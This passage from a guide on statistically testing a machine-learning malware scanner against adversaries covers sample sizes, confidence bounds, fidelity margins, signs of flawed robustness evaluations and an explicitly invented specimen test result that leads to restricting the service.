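| 5% (F1) | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% (X1) | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The owner has to choose a column before starting, because adding campaigns after each success until the result looks acceptable would make a false pass more likely.

Testing F1 with 59 campaigns that each start from scratch would cost about $519,000, at 11 days of labour per campaign and $800 a day. If the testers instead spend eight days building a set of tools and then half a day on each of 59 programs, the labour comes to 37.5 days, or $30,000. The sample then consists of programs all attacked with the same tools. Adding a second team with its own tools would make it less likely that one team's blind spot decides the result.

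A small preliminary test can show that a weak service fails, but not that a strong one passes. If the true rate were 5%, three or more successes in ten campaigns would happen only about 1% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence that the rate is higher.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 attempts are variants of only ten programs, and variants of the same program tend to fail together, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent attempts would. With no successes in ten attempts, the upper limit is 26% rather than 1%.

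Fidelity needs a different calculation. If a copy agrees with the original on a share F of n test inputs, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(F(1 − F) / n)

For a fidelity of 84% on 1,000 inputs, this gives a margin of 2.3 percentage points, so the true value probably lies between 81.7% and 86.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs. For F3, a measured fidelity of 67.6% on 1,000 altered files has a margin of 2.9 points, so the true value could be above the 70% limit. The margin covers only the choice of test inputs, so the owner should also train several copies from different random starting points.

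### Why an adversary is harder to sample

All these bounds assume that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test. That is reasonable for ordinary errors, because next month's harmless files will look much like this month's. But an attacker searches for an attack that works instead of drawing one at random from the tester's list.

Suppose the testers try 300 padded programs and the scanner catches them all. The 1% bound applies only to programs padded the way these testers padded them. If hiding a program inside another program always fools the scanner, the first attacker to try it will succeed. Testing more padded programs would tighten the bound but would not help the owner find this weakness.

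Random testing is poor at finding rare faults. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion cases, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who can search for the failure may need far fewer attempts.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If every attack fails, the results show only that particular testers didn't find one with the methods and budgets they had. The test report should therefore list the methods next to the bound.

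### Signs of a faulty test

A search with 10,000 queries should do better than the same search with 100. If it doesn't, the attack is probably broken. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) found a similar fault in the published test of a defence called Sabre, where the model seemed more robust against 100 attack steps than against one. According to the paper's subtitle, fixing one line of code breaks the defence. The attack's success rate should eventually level off as effort increases, so if it is still rising when the test ends, the testers may have stopped too soon. If they stopped because F1's budget ran out, the result is valid, but the owner should expect a worse result if queries become cheaper.

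If a transfer attack beats a direct one, the defence may be hiding its gradients, or the testers may have set up the direct attack badly. Testers who can attack the model directly can also use anything that a transfer attack finds, so the direct attack should do at least as well. This sign applies only when the testers had the weights or plenty of queries for the direct attack. At the X-ray service, with its 200 images, a transfer attack should do better.

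The report gives no false-positive rate. A detection rate means nothing without the share of harmless files that the scanner also held back.

Testing with only one attacker account makes account closures, rate limits and per-client detectors look much stronger than they are. F1 allows 100 accounts, so the testers need at least 100 and permission to divide the work among them.

Other signs of an unreliable test are less obvious. The Sabre test listed a competing method at 30% accuracy when the true figure was above 90%, which made the new defence look better. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attributes unreliable tests to mismatched models, unchecked attack software, and unequal computing budgets.

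A good way to check the testers' tools is to run them on a version of the scanner with a planted weakness. An attack that can't find this weakness provides no evidence about the real scanner. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of check for any new attack, but warn that even a long checklist can't guarantee a sound test.

### A specimen result for the file scanner

The owner can accept the service as sold only if it meets F1. If it meets F1 only with narrower access, restricting access makes sense. If no usable version meets F1, the owner has to withdraw the service.

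The following invented result is for a scanner that now runs doubtful files on an isolated computer and closes unverified accounts after 100 flagged files. In the restricted version, unverified customers receive only labels, once a day, while verified hospitals still get immediate answers with scores.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Requirement | F1: at most a 5% chance of success per campaign, with at most 1 in 10,000 harmless files held back |
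| Adversary | Knows the features and defences but not the weights; up to 1,000,000 queries, 100 accounts, $10,000 and 30 days |
| Plan, fixed before testing | 93 ransomware programs, one campaign each; pass with at most one success |
| Attacks | Padding and packing, transfer from public substitutes, searches using scores or labels, and attacks adapted to the isolated run |
| Model alone, testers have the weights | 71 successes in 93 campaigns |
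| Normal service, realistic access | 11 successes in 93 campaigns (12%) |
| Median use per campaign, normal service | 310,000 queries, 5,900 flagged queries, 62 accounts, $7,234, 12 days |
| Harm to honest clients, normal service | 62 of 1,000,000 harmless files held back; at most 0.77 in 10,000 with 95% confidence |
| Restricted service, realistic access | 1 success in 93 campaigns on new programs; at most 5.0% with 95% confidence |
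| Harm to honest clients, restricted service | The same 62 files held back; unverified customers wait up to a day and get no scores |
| Not covered | Stolen hospital logins and attack methods that the testers didn't try |
| Decision | Restrict |

Each campaign's cost includes the full eight days of building tools, because F1's attacker has only one program to disguise. Another half day for the program itself brings labour to $6,800. Queries add $310 and accounts add $124.

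The owner can't accept the normal service, because if the true attack success rate against it were 5%, 11 or more successes would happen in fewer than 1% of such tests. The 71 successes against the model alone don't determine whether the service meets the requirement, but they show that the hospitals depend heavily on the rest of the service.

Ten of the 11 successful campaigns used scores and immediate answers to guide the search, so the owner tried restricting both. The eleventh used a public substitute. The second round needed new programs because the owner had designed the restriction after seeing the first results. In every campaign of that round, the testers also tried to get verified as a hospital, but the owner's checks stopped them.

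The restricted service passes, but a second successful attack would have made it fail. The owner should therefore repeat the full test before relaxing the verification rules or returning answers more often.

If the restricted service had failed too, the owner would have had to stop letting the scanner alone decide which files are delivered automatically. Shutting it down could leave hospitals worse off, because it still catches most ordinary malware. The owner could keep it running as one check among several, as long as the hospitals know it doesn't meet F1 and no longer deliver files just because it labels them harmless.
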